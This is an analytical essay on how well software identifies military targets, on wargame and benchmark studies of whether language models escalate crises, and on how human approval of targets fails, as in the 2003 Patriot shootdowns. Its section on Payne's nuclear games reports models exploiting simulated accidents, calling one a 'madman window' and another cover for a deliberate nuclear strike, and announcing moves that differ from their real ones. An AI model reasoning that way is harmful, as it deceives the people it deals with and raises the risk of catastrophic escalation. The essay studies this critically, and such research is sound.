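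## How well machines identify targets, and what testing can show

Most published results on machine recognition are for tasks much easier than telling a civilian from a fighter. Software has to detect that something is a person or a vehicle, recognise a weapon or a uniform, and then judge whether the law permits an attack. There are fewer public results for the harder tasks, and there appear to be none for legal status.

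### Detecting a person or a vehicle

A detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives the box a label and a confidence level. Researchers usually score detectors by "average precision", which runs from 0 to 100%. The score rises when a detector finds more of the objects and falls when it raises false alarms, so a score of 75% does not mean that the detector is right three times out of four. In the most common version, a box counts as correct if it has the right label and the area it shares with the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover.

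Detectors can do well on scenes like those in their training data. *UAVD-Mamba* (2025) gives results for DroneVehicle, a collection of 28,439 pairs of colour and infrared images showing five types of vehicle. Using the colour images, a standard detector, YOLOv11, scored 96.4% on cars and 95.0% on buses, but only 56.3% on vans. It averaged 75.3% across all five types.

Scores are much lower on unfamiliar images. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of publicly available detectors on new military footage. The researchers came from European institutes and arms companies, and only their consortium had access to the footage, so none of the detectors could have been trained on it. It consisted of 3,316 frames of people and vehicles, some filmed in snow near Kongsberg, Norway,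 and the rest in milder, sometimes rainy weather at Fontevraud, France. Trees hid some of the objects.

The detectors only had to choose between "person" and "vehicle", so a family car and a T-72 tank counted as the same thing. Even so, the best scored 29.3%, and YOLOv11 scored 24.5%. On a stricter version of the score that demands more accurate boxes, none reached 10% for small objects filmed from the air. These objects were smaller than about 32 by 32 pixels, as a person might be in footage from a high-flying drone.

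These numbers probably understate how well the technology would work in service. The detectors had trained mostly on civilian images, whereas an army would train them on its own. Some also scored lower for leaving a tank's gun barrel outside the box, which Liezenga and colleagues doubt would matter in an operation. The detectors did far better on people who filled more of the frame, with the best scores passing 60% even on the stricter measure. The researchers still conclude that training on military images is crucial, and such images are scarce.

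### Recognising a weapon or a uniform

Some weapon detectors have had impressive test results. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) tested a detector on 2,191 images not used to train it. The detector found 90.2% of the weapons, and 94.3% of the objects it reported as weapons were weapons. However, about 80% of the test images contained a weapon, a much higher share than in footage of almost any street.

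The training images also differ from what a weapon's sensors would pick up in war. *Gun Detection Using Combined Human Pose and Weapon Appearance* (2025) uses a database of guns in films, along with images that its researchers made with generative AI. It notes that people watching security cameras also mistake everyday objects for firearms. *Real-Time Threat Detection from Surveillance Cameras using Machine Learning* (2026) reports that public collections consist mainly of firearms and knives and include few Indian scenes. Its researchers therefore filmed iron, wooden and plastic rods with a smartphone and selected 336 frames. Software trained on these frames could flag a rod as a weapon, even though most people who carry rods through a village are not about to attack anyone.

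Researchers have paid less attention to uniforms. *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums* (Shuvo, Panth and colleagues, 2026) used 1,700 drone images with labels for seven kinds of military object, including "soldier". Average precision was between 60% and 70%, depending on the type of image. The images had no label for civilians, so the test could not show how often the software would mistake a civilian for a soldier.

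The study's difficult conditions were also artificial. To imitate a thermal camera, Shuvo and colleagues converted ordinary pictures to grey and recoloured them by brightness, so a warm man in dark clothes would look cold. When they added light fog and blur, the software found only about 56% of the objects.

A more useful test would mix soldiers and civilians in the same drone footage and count how often software confused them. There seem to be no public results from such a test, and no public error rate for recognising surrender on a battlefield. Armies and manufacturers may have run such tests in secret, but outsiders can't check them.

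### Judging status

Nobody appears to have published a test in which software decides whether people are directly participating in hostilities. Whether someone is doing so depends on the harm their act is likely to cause, how directly it would cause that harm, and the purpose of the act. The right answer is often unknown even afterwards.

The closest public results come from crime videos. *Federated Learning for Video Violence Detection* (2025) tested three vision-language models, which take in pictures as well as text, on UCF-Crime, a collection of surveillance videos. Without special training, the models sorted each video into one of 14 classes, including "normal". The best model was right 65.31% of the time. When unsure, the models tended to answer "normal".

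In a weapon, that tendency would protect civilians, as the legal presumption of civilian status does in cases of doubt, but it would also let some attackers through. Identifying a crime is also easier than judging whether someone is a lawful target, because a robbery is usually recognizable by sight.

Older figures for military scenes are similar. *Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that the leading commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored between about 55% and 65% on one collection of images. Those models are now several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence of what a current model could do.

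Neither supporters nor opponents of autonomous weapons can claim to know how well machines perform a task that nobody has tested in public. An army could partly settle the question by filming actors in staged scenes, such as one man burying a dummy bomb and another repairing a pipe, and showing the same footage to soldiers and software. The script would supply the right answers, which are often unavailable after real strikes. Actors may give themselves away in ways that a real bomber would not, but that would affect the scores of both the soldiers and the software.

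### Twenty fighters among a thousand people

Even an accurate classifier can flag more civilians than fighters if fighters are rare. Suppose a town has 1,000 people, 20 of them fighters, and a classifier correctly identifies 95% of the fighters and 95% of the civilians. It flags 19 of the 20 fighters, but it also flags 49 of the 980 civilians. Only 28% of the 68 people flagged are fighters.

If the classifier correctly identifies 99% of civilians instead, it wrongly flags about 10 of them, so roughly a third of the people flagged are still civilians. The table shows how much the result depends on where the army uses the classifier. In every row, the classifier correctly identifies 95% of fighters.

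| Fighters per 1,000 people | Accuracy on civilians | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Share of those flagged who are fighters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 95% | 19 | 49 | 28% |
| 20 | 99% | 19 | about 10 | 66% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 19 | about 1 | 95% |
| 500 | 95% | 475 | 25 | 95% |
| 2 | 95% | about 2 | about 50 | 4% |

The same classifier could be fairly reliable against a trench line and useless in a market. This supports both Arkin's preference for using robots where they would meet few civilians and Ramos's worry about enemies who hide among civilians.

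The weapon detector's 94.3% has the same weakness. If each picture with a weapon contained exactly one, the detector would have found about 1,576 weapons and raised about 95 false alarms, or roughly four for every 100 pictures. At the same rates, 1,000 pictures containing only 20 weapons would produce 18 correct detections and about 43 false alarms. The share of correct reports would drop from 94% to about 29% without any change to the software. The designers partly reduce this problem in use by filtering out less confident detections and requiring a weapon to appear in several frames.

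The same arithmetic applies to soldiers, so any objection to machines that rests on base rates is also an objection to soldiers. A sentry who correctly identifies 95% of fighters and 95% of civilians would also flag 19 fighters and 49 civilians as fighters. This may help explain why most of the people American soldiers killed at Iraqi checkpoints were civilians, since few drivers were bombers.

A patrol might look hard at 30 people in a morning, while a drone could scan all 1,000 in minutes and then move on to the next town. At the same error rate, the drone would flag far more civilians. These errors are less serious if a flag only prompts a second look. A second, independent check with 95% accuracy would clear all but two or three of the 49 flagged civilians and still catch 18 of the fighters.

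The second check helps only if it is independent. Calling out to a suspect yields new information, but a person who only glances at an image the software misclassified may well make the same mistake. This is a risk with systems that propose people as targets, such as Israel's Lavender.

### What a clean test record proves

Suppose an army shows a weapon 300 civilians and the weapon flags none of them as targets. Its true error rate could still be above zero. If the weapon wrongly flags a proportion *p* of civilians, the chance that it makes no errors in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For an error rate of 1% and 300 trials, that chance is about 5%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%, but not that it is much lower. A weapon that wrongly flagged one civilian in 200 would pass the same test 22% of the time.

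As a rule of thumb, a test without errors rules out error rates above three divided by the number of trials. Showing that a weapon's error rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 trials without an error, or more than 4,700 if it makes one mistake. In a town with 20 fighters per 1,000 people, 95% of those flagged would be fighters if the error rate were 0.1%.

Comparing the weapon with soldiers takes even more testing. If soldiers wrongly flagged 1% of civilians and the weapon 0.5%, a test would need nearly 5,000 trials of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Showing both the same scenes could reduce that number.

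The trials also have to be independent. Three hundred frames of one man crossing a road are closer to one trial than to 300. The 3,316 frames that Liezenga and colleagues used come from only 80 videos, shot at two sites. All the aerial footage is from France and all the ground-level footage is from Norway, so nobody can tell how much of the difference between the scores comes from camera position and how much from location.

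A system can have a low average error rate and still fail on hard cases. If 290 of the 300 civilians were walking past with shopping and 10 were digging beside a road, the 1% bound would apply to that mixture. Ten trials without an error would rule out only error rates above about 26% for the people digging. Simulation can produce a million trials quickly, but the resulting bound applies only to the simulated town.

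Supporters of these weapons could fairly reply that armies accept much less proof from soldiers, since no recruit has to judge 3,000 civilians correctly before getting a rifle. But a hidden fault in one soldier does not recur in all the others.

### When the battlefield differs from the test

The bound holds only if conditions in use resemble those in the test, and in war they may not. The snow might melt, the enemy might change uniform, or refugees might move into an area that was empty last week. When refugees arrive, the base rate of combatants also falls, so a larger share of the people flagged will be civilians even if the software is as accurate as before.

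Training a detector for one setting can make it worse in another. Liezenga and colleagues gave their best detector extra training on drone pictures of Chinese cities. Its score on aerial footage rose from 18.7% to 25.8%, but its score on footage from the ground fell from 29.7% to 21.9%. An army would therefore have to test the detector in each setting where it planned to use it. Soldiers also do worse in unfamiliar places, but a soldier new to a town usually knows that he doesn't understand it, whereas software can assign high confidence to its reading of a scene unlike anything in its training.

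Deception is harder to account for statistically, because the formula applies to random trials and an enemy does not choose conditions at random. A weapon that fails once in 1,000 random trials may fail every time against someone who has worked out what causes the failure. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, defenders in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. It is unclear whether this works.

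People are easy to deceive too, and car bombers in Iraq did it by driving ordinary cars. An army can have its own experts try to fool a weapon before the enemy does. Such tests reveal weaknesses for engineers to fix, but they do not yield an error rate, because the enemy may think of a trick the experts missed.

Weapons that run identical software make their remaining errors at the same time. Imagine a program that works well except during the harvest, when it mistakes farmers carrying long tools for men with rifles. An army that tests it in spring could collect 3,000 trials without an error. In the first week of the harvest, every copy along the front might make the same mistake, perhaps before anyone has reported it. A thousand soldiers would also misjudge some farmers, but their mistakes would not all begin at once.

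Engineers could then correct every copy at once, but the corrected program would not be the one that passed the 3,000 trials. A small patch may not make the earlier evidence worthless, but retraining might, since one detector's retraining improved it from the air and made it worse on the ground. The army would have to repeat at least some of the tests, and during a war it would be under pressure to skip them.

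### Ten drones near Bakhmut

Combat could supply the evidence that test ranges do not, if somebody recorded what the weapons' sensors detected and what the weapons hit. The most direct account of autonomous weapons killing soldiers is the Ukrainian developer's claim about ten drones, and it lacks those records. The developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy of Aero Center, described the operation to *New Scientist* about two years after it took place.

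The quadcopters flew for about ten minutes, covering three to five kilometres towards the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, and then switched to full autonomy. Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні* reports that the operators had no video and could not intervene. Piloted drones later flew over the area to see what had happened. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) reports a toll of "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

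The basic claim is plausible, since the technology it requires existed in 2024. But it comes from a manufacturer who wants Ukraine to relax its ban on full autonomy in the final stage of an attack. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) qualifies the report with "if true". The later flight could not show how the men died, and on a busy front, artillery or a piloted drone might have killed them. Only three targets are known, so most of the ten drones are unaccounted for.

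The drones were to destroy whatever they recognised in a particular area, with no instruction to spare anyone. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," Kokhanovskyy said. Civilians' safety depended on the people who chose the area being right that no civilians were in it. Nobody has reported that the drones saw a civilian and held back, so no known trial provides evidence about misidentifying civilians.

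The test was a one-off. Ukraine's defence ministry requires a person to identify and confirm the target, according to Glavcom, although officials are talking to companies about loosening the rule.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

More physical evidence survives from the Russian attack on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. Besides the cameras, the Nvidia minicomputer and the missing antenna, Ukrainian investigators had other reasons to think the drone chose its final target by itself. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of an August *New York Times* investigation, reports that the drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The minicomputer's unencrypted contents included pictures of the terrain for navigation and code showing what kinds of target the drone had been trained to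 recognise.

Together these make a good case that nobody was steering the drone at the end. The code is the strongest evidence, since a drone that simply flies to fixed coordinates could also lack an antenna. But the evidence comes from one side in the war, and Outlook India (2026) notes that Russia has not publicly confirmed it. Reporters photographed the computers in two drones that had failed to explode, but, as Meduza points out, the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the newspaper's article.

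The software also made a narrower choice than headlines about a "fully autonomous" killer suggest. Human operators sent the drone to that petrol station, and investigators believe the software was meant to find an object there, probably a propane tank, and dive at it. If so, the drone fits the definition of an autonomous weapon, because no person picked the tank. But people had already decided to attack a place where civilians were likely to be.

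The drone failed to clear a block of flats on its approach, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, Tom's Hardware reports. The three people died because of this navigation failure, not because software mistook them for fighters. Even 3,000 perfect results in a test of how well the drone recognised propane tanks would not have predicted it. The attack is evidence that autonomous weapons can kill civilians, but not of how often they misidentify them.

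León Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) argues in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that when a drone flies without a link to its operators, nobody can verify what it saw or targeted, even afterwards. This seems a little too strong, since he himself cites forensic findings about the July attack, including recovered code that lists types of target. But the code does not show which object the drone picked out in its last seconds. An army could make its drones store the image that triggered each attack, but a drone that explodes as intended is likely to destroy the recording, and jamming may stop it from sending a copy first.

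## Whether AI systems escalate more than people

There is no public record of a crisis in which AI systems made the main decisions, so the evidence on how they escalate comes mostly from wargames, in which players act as governments or commanders in an invented conflict. Some researchers have given human players imaginary autonomous weapons, while others have let language models play the leaders. Very few have put people and machines through the same crisis, which a fair comparison would require.

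### RAND's game with autonomous weapons

RAND's report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) includes a wargame set in a future where China dominates its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea try to balance against it, and every side has AI and autonomous systems. Yuna Wong, the report's lead author, said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that her team wanted to know whether decisions made at machine speed could lead to equally fast escalation.

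In the game, the AI systems escalated more than people did. Their speed led to inadvertent escalation, and Wong said the machines escalated in ways that the humans "didn't expect and couldn't manage". Her team had speculated that robots might destroy each other without anyone caring, but the fighting went on to kill people, and she said it was a different game after the first deaths. This fits Lin-Greenberg's finding that leaders respond more mildly to losing a drone than to losing a crew, but it also suggests that the restraint may last only until somebody dies.

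Some of the escalation came from the human players, who switched their systems to different levels of autonomy to signal resolve and commitment. Setting a weapon to fire by itself makes sense as a threat, because the enemy can't hope that an operator will hesitate. But it also removes the person who might have noticed that the threat had worked, along with the delay that could slow a flash war.

RAND calls the study exploratory, and a single game can't show how often such a crisis would escalate. Wong's team would have needed a second game, with similar players and crewed weapons, to find out whether the humans would have escalated anyway. The weapons were imaginary, so they behaved as people in 2020 assumed such weapons would.

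The report adds that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals of de-escalation. This is a prediction that the game did not test. It also isn't independent of Laird's warning that autonomous weapons might treat a lull as a chance to attack, because Laird co-wrote the report.

### Language models take over as leaders

In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models play the leaders of eight simulated countries. According to Elbaum and Panter's *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), the same model ran all eight countries in a game, and each day, for two weeks, each country chose from 27 actions. Rivera's team tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0. All five escalated at first, even when the game began without a conflict, and none de-escalated over the course of a game.

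GPT-4-Base escalated the most. It was the only one of the five models not trained with human feedback, a process in which people rate a model's answers and developers reward the kind the raters prefer. This hints that such training can make a model less likely to escalate, but a single model is weak evidence, and all five are now several generations old.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared the choices of 107 national security experts with those of language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The abstract of an early version reports considerable agreement between the experts and the models.

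Other researchers have summarised the results less favourably. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, says the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, while Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, say only that they could be. Both also report that the models' answers changed with the scenario. These accounts are compatible, since a model could agree with people on most choices and still be more aggressive on a few, which might be the ones that matter most in a crisis.

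The experiment offered no nuclear options, and the experts' decisions put no real country at risk, so it cannot show how a model would compare with a president deciding whether to use nuclear weapons. It is still the most relevant study here because the others have no human players to compare with the models.

### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers that loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One country had more nuclear warheads, and the other had far more troops. Each model played each rival six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

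Each turn worked like this:

1. Each model assessed the crisis, its opponent's credibility and its own abilities.
2. It predicted what its opponent would do next.
3. It announced a move and then chose its real move, which could be different.
4. The program revealed both moves together. Territory shifted towards the side that had chosen the more escalatory one, and a bigger gap between the moves meant a bigger shift.

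The models chose from a ladder of 30 options. The lowest eight were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. The next option up, "Return to Start Line", sent all forces back to their pre-crisis positions. Eleven conventional options ran from formal protests to all-out war, and ten nuclear ones ended with an attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Once a model reached the nuclear options, the program sometimes raised its move by one to three rungs to imitate an accident, and told only that model about the change.

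Tactical nuclear strikes, which hit military targets short of an all-out attack, took place in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war happened only three times. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule twice turned a lesser move by GPT-5.2 into a full attack.

No model ever chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing, but the models did sometimes de-escalate. They moved to less violent options, and they chose "Return to Start Line" 45 times, or 6.9% of the time. That option sends every soldier back to where the crisis began, which lowers the risk of more violence, however it is classified on the ladder.

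GPT-5.2 escalated much further when a game had a deadline. In games without one, the highest level it reached was typically about as serious as moving tactical nuclear weapons forward. In games with a deadline, it typically went beyond threatening to destroy cities. Payne used different scenarios for the two kinds of game, so he cannot fully separate the deadline's effect from that of other differences between them. Still, an army that tested this model only in slow crises could have judged it too timid and not expected it to escalate so far in a fast one.

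A government that has fired by mistake can try to prevent further escalation by saying so before the other side responds. Payne's models could have used their public statements for this, but in the passages he quotes, they considered how to exploit the accident instead. GPT-5.2 reasoned that one of its own accidents had opened a "'madman' window", because its opponent might now believe it was willing to escalate unpredictably. Claude reasoned that another accident could provide cover for a deliberate nuclear move. A human leader might have the same idea, but it is the opposite of what people hope for from a calm machine.

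### Why nobody gave way

Payne had no human control group, so his games cannot show that models escalate more than people. He calls the models' use of nuclear weapons high by historical standards, because no country has used one in war since 1945. But he accepts that people might break the taboo on using them under enough pressure.

His games put the leaders under a lot of pressure. In one scenario, each leader was told that the side that struck first would probably survive, that the side that hesitated faced "total annihilation", and that success required decisive nuclear action. A model that launched nuclear weapons in that game was following its briefing, and many people might have done the same. In another scenario, allies had warned they would reconsider their security commitments if the leader backed down.

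The scoring also gave a model trying to win little reason to offer concessions. A side that made one lost territory to an opponent that kept escalating, and neither side could win by reaching a settlement. In the games without deadlines, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its matches against other models, largely because they exploited its restraint.

But the rules can't be the whole explanation. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a game about alliances, neither side went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, although the game ran for 40 turns and one side slowly lost ground. So the model could hold back under these rules. The smallest concession was also only a symbolic gesture, which would have lost a side hardly more territory than returning to the start line. It is odd that no model tried it in roughly 650 choices.

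Payne suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to capitulate, or that models treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. Both seem possible. He could test the second explanation by adding a scenario in which backing down improves a leader's reputation, or by giving both sides a good score if they settle. If the models still never backed down, the rules would be a much less likely explanation.

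### The same question, asked five times

The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark uses a much simpler task. Jensen's team, from the Washington think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, half of them about escalation. They varied which real country was making the decision and sometimes added sentences that raised the pressure. Eight models answered every version five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

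In the escalation scenarios, each model had five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The share of answers in which a model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Almost all of these were threats. Every model chose nuclear use in under 2% of its answers, and Claude never chose it. Gemini chose no escalation most often, in 58% of its answers, but it also chose nuclear use most often.

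Much of the apparent contradiction with Payne's results comes from what the two studies count. A government can choose "no escalation" without making a concession, since it can still keep its troops in place, protest and impose sanctions. Payne's ladder treats protests and sanctions as steps up. The table matches some moves from his ladder to the benchmark option each would probably fall under.

| Move | Payne's 30-option ladder | The benchmark's five options |
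|---|---|---|
| Withdraw from forward outposts | Concession | No escalation |
| Return all forces to pre-crisis positions | Status quo | No escalation |
| Recall the ambassador | Conventional escalation | No escalation |
| Hold large military exercises | Conventional escalation | Threat of conventional force |
| Move tactical nuclear weapons forward | Nuclear escalation | Threat of nuclear force |

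A model that recalled its ambassador in every crisis would therefore never make a concession in Payne's study and would always choose "no escalation" in the benchmark.

The studies also report nuclear use differently. Payne's 95% is a share of games, while the benchmark's figure of under 2% is a share of answers. Because each game involves many choices, a low rate per choice can still mean that many games include a nuclear strike. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, with two choices per turn. If each of the roughly 31 choices independently had a 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, about 47% of games (1 − 0.98^31) would include at least one.

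That arithmetic explains only part of the gap. At least 268 of the choices in Payne's games, about 41%, were at levels he classed as nuclear, compared with 8% to 23% of the benchmark's escalation answers. Payne's category is a little broader, because it includes steps such as announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration. But both studies included GPT-5.2, so the difference can't come only from the choice of models.

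The most likely remaining cause is the opponent. In the benchmark, a model answers once and its answer has no consequences, whereas in Payne's games the model faces a rival that remembers its last moves and gains territory when the model holds back. A threatening briefing alone seems to matter less. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences that described the state's survival as in danger and raised a nuclear strike as a possible response, nuclear answers rose significantly for only three of the eight models, and by at most 8.3 percentage points. But Payne's briefings were longer and more insistent, so wording may have had a larger effect in his games.

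The country in the decision-maker's role made more difference. The models chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea but in about 10% when advising the United States. Some of this may be sensible, since countries have different nuclear doctrines, and Pakistan's threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. It could also reflect how particular countries are described in the training data. Jensen and colleagues can't tell which, and they don't call the difference a bias.

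The results also raise doubts about reliability. Each escalation prompt was run five times, with only the order of the options changed. All five runs gave the same answer for just 43% of the prompts. For 24%, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked once might be advised to threaten nuclear war without learning that another run would have recommended a non-nuclear option.

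Consistent advice is not necessarily safe. Gemini gave the most consistent answers on escalation but also chose nuclear use most often. We also do not know how consistent people would be, because nobody put the same scenarios to human experts, let alone five times each. Jensen and colleagues want future researchers to collect expert answers, though they expect experts to disagree sharply and think a large group would be needed.

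The multiple-choice format also hides some caution. In a small check, the researchers added "None of the above" and let the models write their own recommendation. The models chose this option in 12 of 64 escalation answers. Most of their recommendations resembled one of the original choices, often with conditions attached, such as diplomacy with some pressure held in reserve. Real advisers often make such proposals, which a fixed list mostly excludes.

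### What a sentence of instructions can do

If wording and rules influence escalation, a user might be able to reduce escalation by changing them. Elbaum and Panter tested this with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, in a version of Rivera's game that began without a conflict. They tried two kinds of change and ran ten games for each setting.

Lowering the model's "temperature", a setting that controls how random its output is, from 1 to 0.01 cut the average escalation score by 48%. Adding fewer than 50 words to the model's instructions also lowered the score. The reduction was 57% when the added text told the model to think privately about ways to de-escalate before acting, but only 8% when it summarised research on escalation.

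Nuclear actions disappeared under the de-escalation instruction, but they were already rare. The unmodified model averaged 0.08 nuclear actions per country per game, or about six across ten games with eight countries each. With the instruction, the countries still escalated over the two weeks, but less steeply.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that it is too early to restrict the use of language models in national security. Their results do weaken the claim that such models are bound to escalate, since adding one sentence can halve the tendency. But a frightened government could leave that sentence out, or replace it with one about showing strength. A useful adviser also has to reduce the danger without giving up what it is supposed to protect, and the study didn't measure whether the simulated countries achieved their aims. A country that gave away everything could have scored very well.

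In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory found a similar effect when they changed the players' goals. They simulated a crisis between two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, with a long-standing border dispute. The AI players wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a list, and at first they also set their own goals.

In the first version, the players avoided war, although they carried out nuclear demonstrations. The researchers then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons to raise the stakes. The players avoided war again, this time without demonstrations. Finally, the researchers told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

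League and Dawson suspect that the games' objectives cause much of the escalation that other researchers have blamed on the models. They are responding to Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who think the cause is training text that contains far more about coercion and deterrence than about calming a crisis. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they can't tell which explanation is right. Their games also differed from Payne's in two ways at once, since his players had set goals and a fixed list of moves. They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, changing the goals and the type of move separately.

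Even if they are right about objectives, the finding is only partly reassuring. Real governments have objectives too, and one might tell its advisers something close to "resolve the dispute on our terms." A person given that instruction might also escalate. The proposed runs would show what makes a model escalate, but someone would have to give human players the same instructions to find out whether the model escalates more than people do.

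Running a game a thousand times with the same model would measure very precisely how that model tends to act, but not whether it acts well. League and Dawson describe a set of Napoleonic wargames in which France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. The model seemed to be reproducing the historical record. A real nuclear crisis would have few precedents, so good answers about 1812 or 1962 might not carry over to it.

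### An adviser and a weapon

These studies of language models concern government-level advice or decisions. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said, in some form, that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Payne says nobody proposes handing those decisions to language models. His results are most relevant to software that suggests options or summarises a crisis for a president.

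An autonomous weapon only chooses whether to fire, and reputation and territory do not affect that choice unless someone has programmed it to consider them. The Phalanx gun on a warship, for example, does not decide whether to make concessions or threaten a nuclear strike in a border dispute. Payne's finding that models never conceded is therefore almost no evidence of whether such a gun would fire too soon.

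A weapon can still start or worsen a conflict without any aggressive reasoning. In the example of the disputed strait, A's drones fired because jamming and approaching aircraft matched a rule. They would have fired even if a language model advising A's government had always recommended restraint. Conversely, an adviser that always recommended attack would not start a conflict if the leader ignored it and the weapons needed a person's approval.

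Research on uncrewed weapons therefore addresses different questions. CNA's *Summary Impact of Unmanned Systems to Escalation Dynamics* repeats the warning that leaders may take risks with such weapons that they would not take with crewed ones. It adds that inadvertent escalation can become more likely while countries are still deciding what counts as a serious provocation. In 2016, for example, China seized an American underwater drone and called the drone a hazard to navigation, while the United States called the seizure unlawful. Neither of the paper's points depends on how advanced the drone's software is, so both also apply to remotely controlled drones.

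Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020), in *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, adapted a commercial tabletop game to compare remotely operated and fully autonomous vehicles in small ground battles. A game like this can show which vehicle does better once both sides are fighting, but not whether an autonomous vehicle would start a fight that a human crew would have avoided. To test that, researchers would need encounters that could still end peacefully, such as two patrols meeting on a disputed road. They could run each encounter with human crews and with the weapon's own software, and count how often each fired first and how often each failed to stop a real attack.

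The gap would narrow if an army used a language model to interpret broad orders for its weapons, such as Horowitz and Scharre's "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war". The model's tendency to escalate might then directly affect when a drone fired. But none of these studies tested a model in that role, where it would have to interpret radar tracks within seconds rather than respond to a written briefing once per turn.

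An adviser can also affect weapons that contain no language model. If it recommended a show of resolve, a government might switch its drones to a more autonomous setting, as the human players did in RAND's game. Even if the advice were moderate and the drones followed their rules exactly, the crisis might still get worse because nobody had tested the two together.

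## Whether a person who approves targets still exercises judgement

The usual safeguard for software that proposes targets is a person who must approve each attack. This safeguard preserves human judgement only if the person actually assesses each target. Someone who presses "approve" whenever a target appears adds a short delay but no understanding of the driver, the crowd or the crisis.

Real judgement seems to need at least four things:

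- **Time** to look at the evidence and change one's mind.
- **Independent information**, such as a second sensor or a call to another unit.
- **Competence to doubt the machine**, which means knowing what it tends to get wrong and what its false alarms look like.
- **Authority to refuse** without first having to prove that the machine is mistaken.

In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini ask for similar things, including training in the system's limits and a comprehensible account of why it recommends an attack. Such an account is useful, but it isn't independent information, because a computer that mistakes a jet for a missile can still produce a clear explanation for that identification.

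### One minute to identify a Tornado

The Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

The first was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry, which reconstructed the events roughly as follows.

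1. The Tornado began its descent, at about 18,000 feet.
2. The Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. The computer's criteria covered the many such missiles available worldwide, so they were broad enough to fit a descending jet.
3. The battery sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado did not reply, because its equipment had a fault that its crew did not know about. Nobody had loaded the codes that the battery needed for a second, unencrypted query.
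4. The Patriot's crew saw the symbol for a missile coming straight at them. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

The crew were free to hold fire, but they had little of the information or training they needed to judge whether they should. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio and could not see the wider picture of the airspace. They had been taught to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had not focused on false alarms. The RAF board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

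US Central Command's inquiry concluded that the crew had followed the rules and fired in "perceived self-defense", according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Both findings can be right, because the crew did what the army had trained them to do, and that training had not prepared them to disagree with the computer.

### "Bring your launchers to ready"

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders added a check before firing. They left the Patriots in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so no missile could launch until someone made a launcher ready. The second shootdown happened under this arrangement, on 2 April.

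John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on the Patriot missile system since the late 1970s. According to his *Patriot Wars* (2017), electromagnetic interference made the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare the launchers, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for a ballistic missile but hit a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

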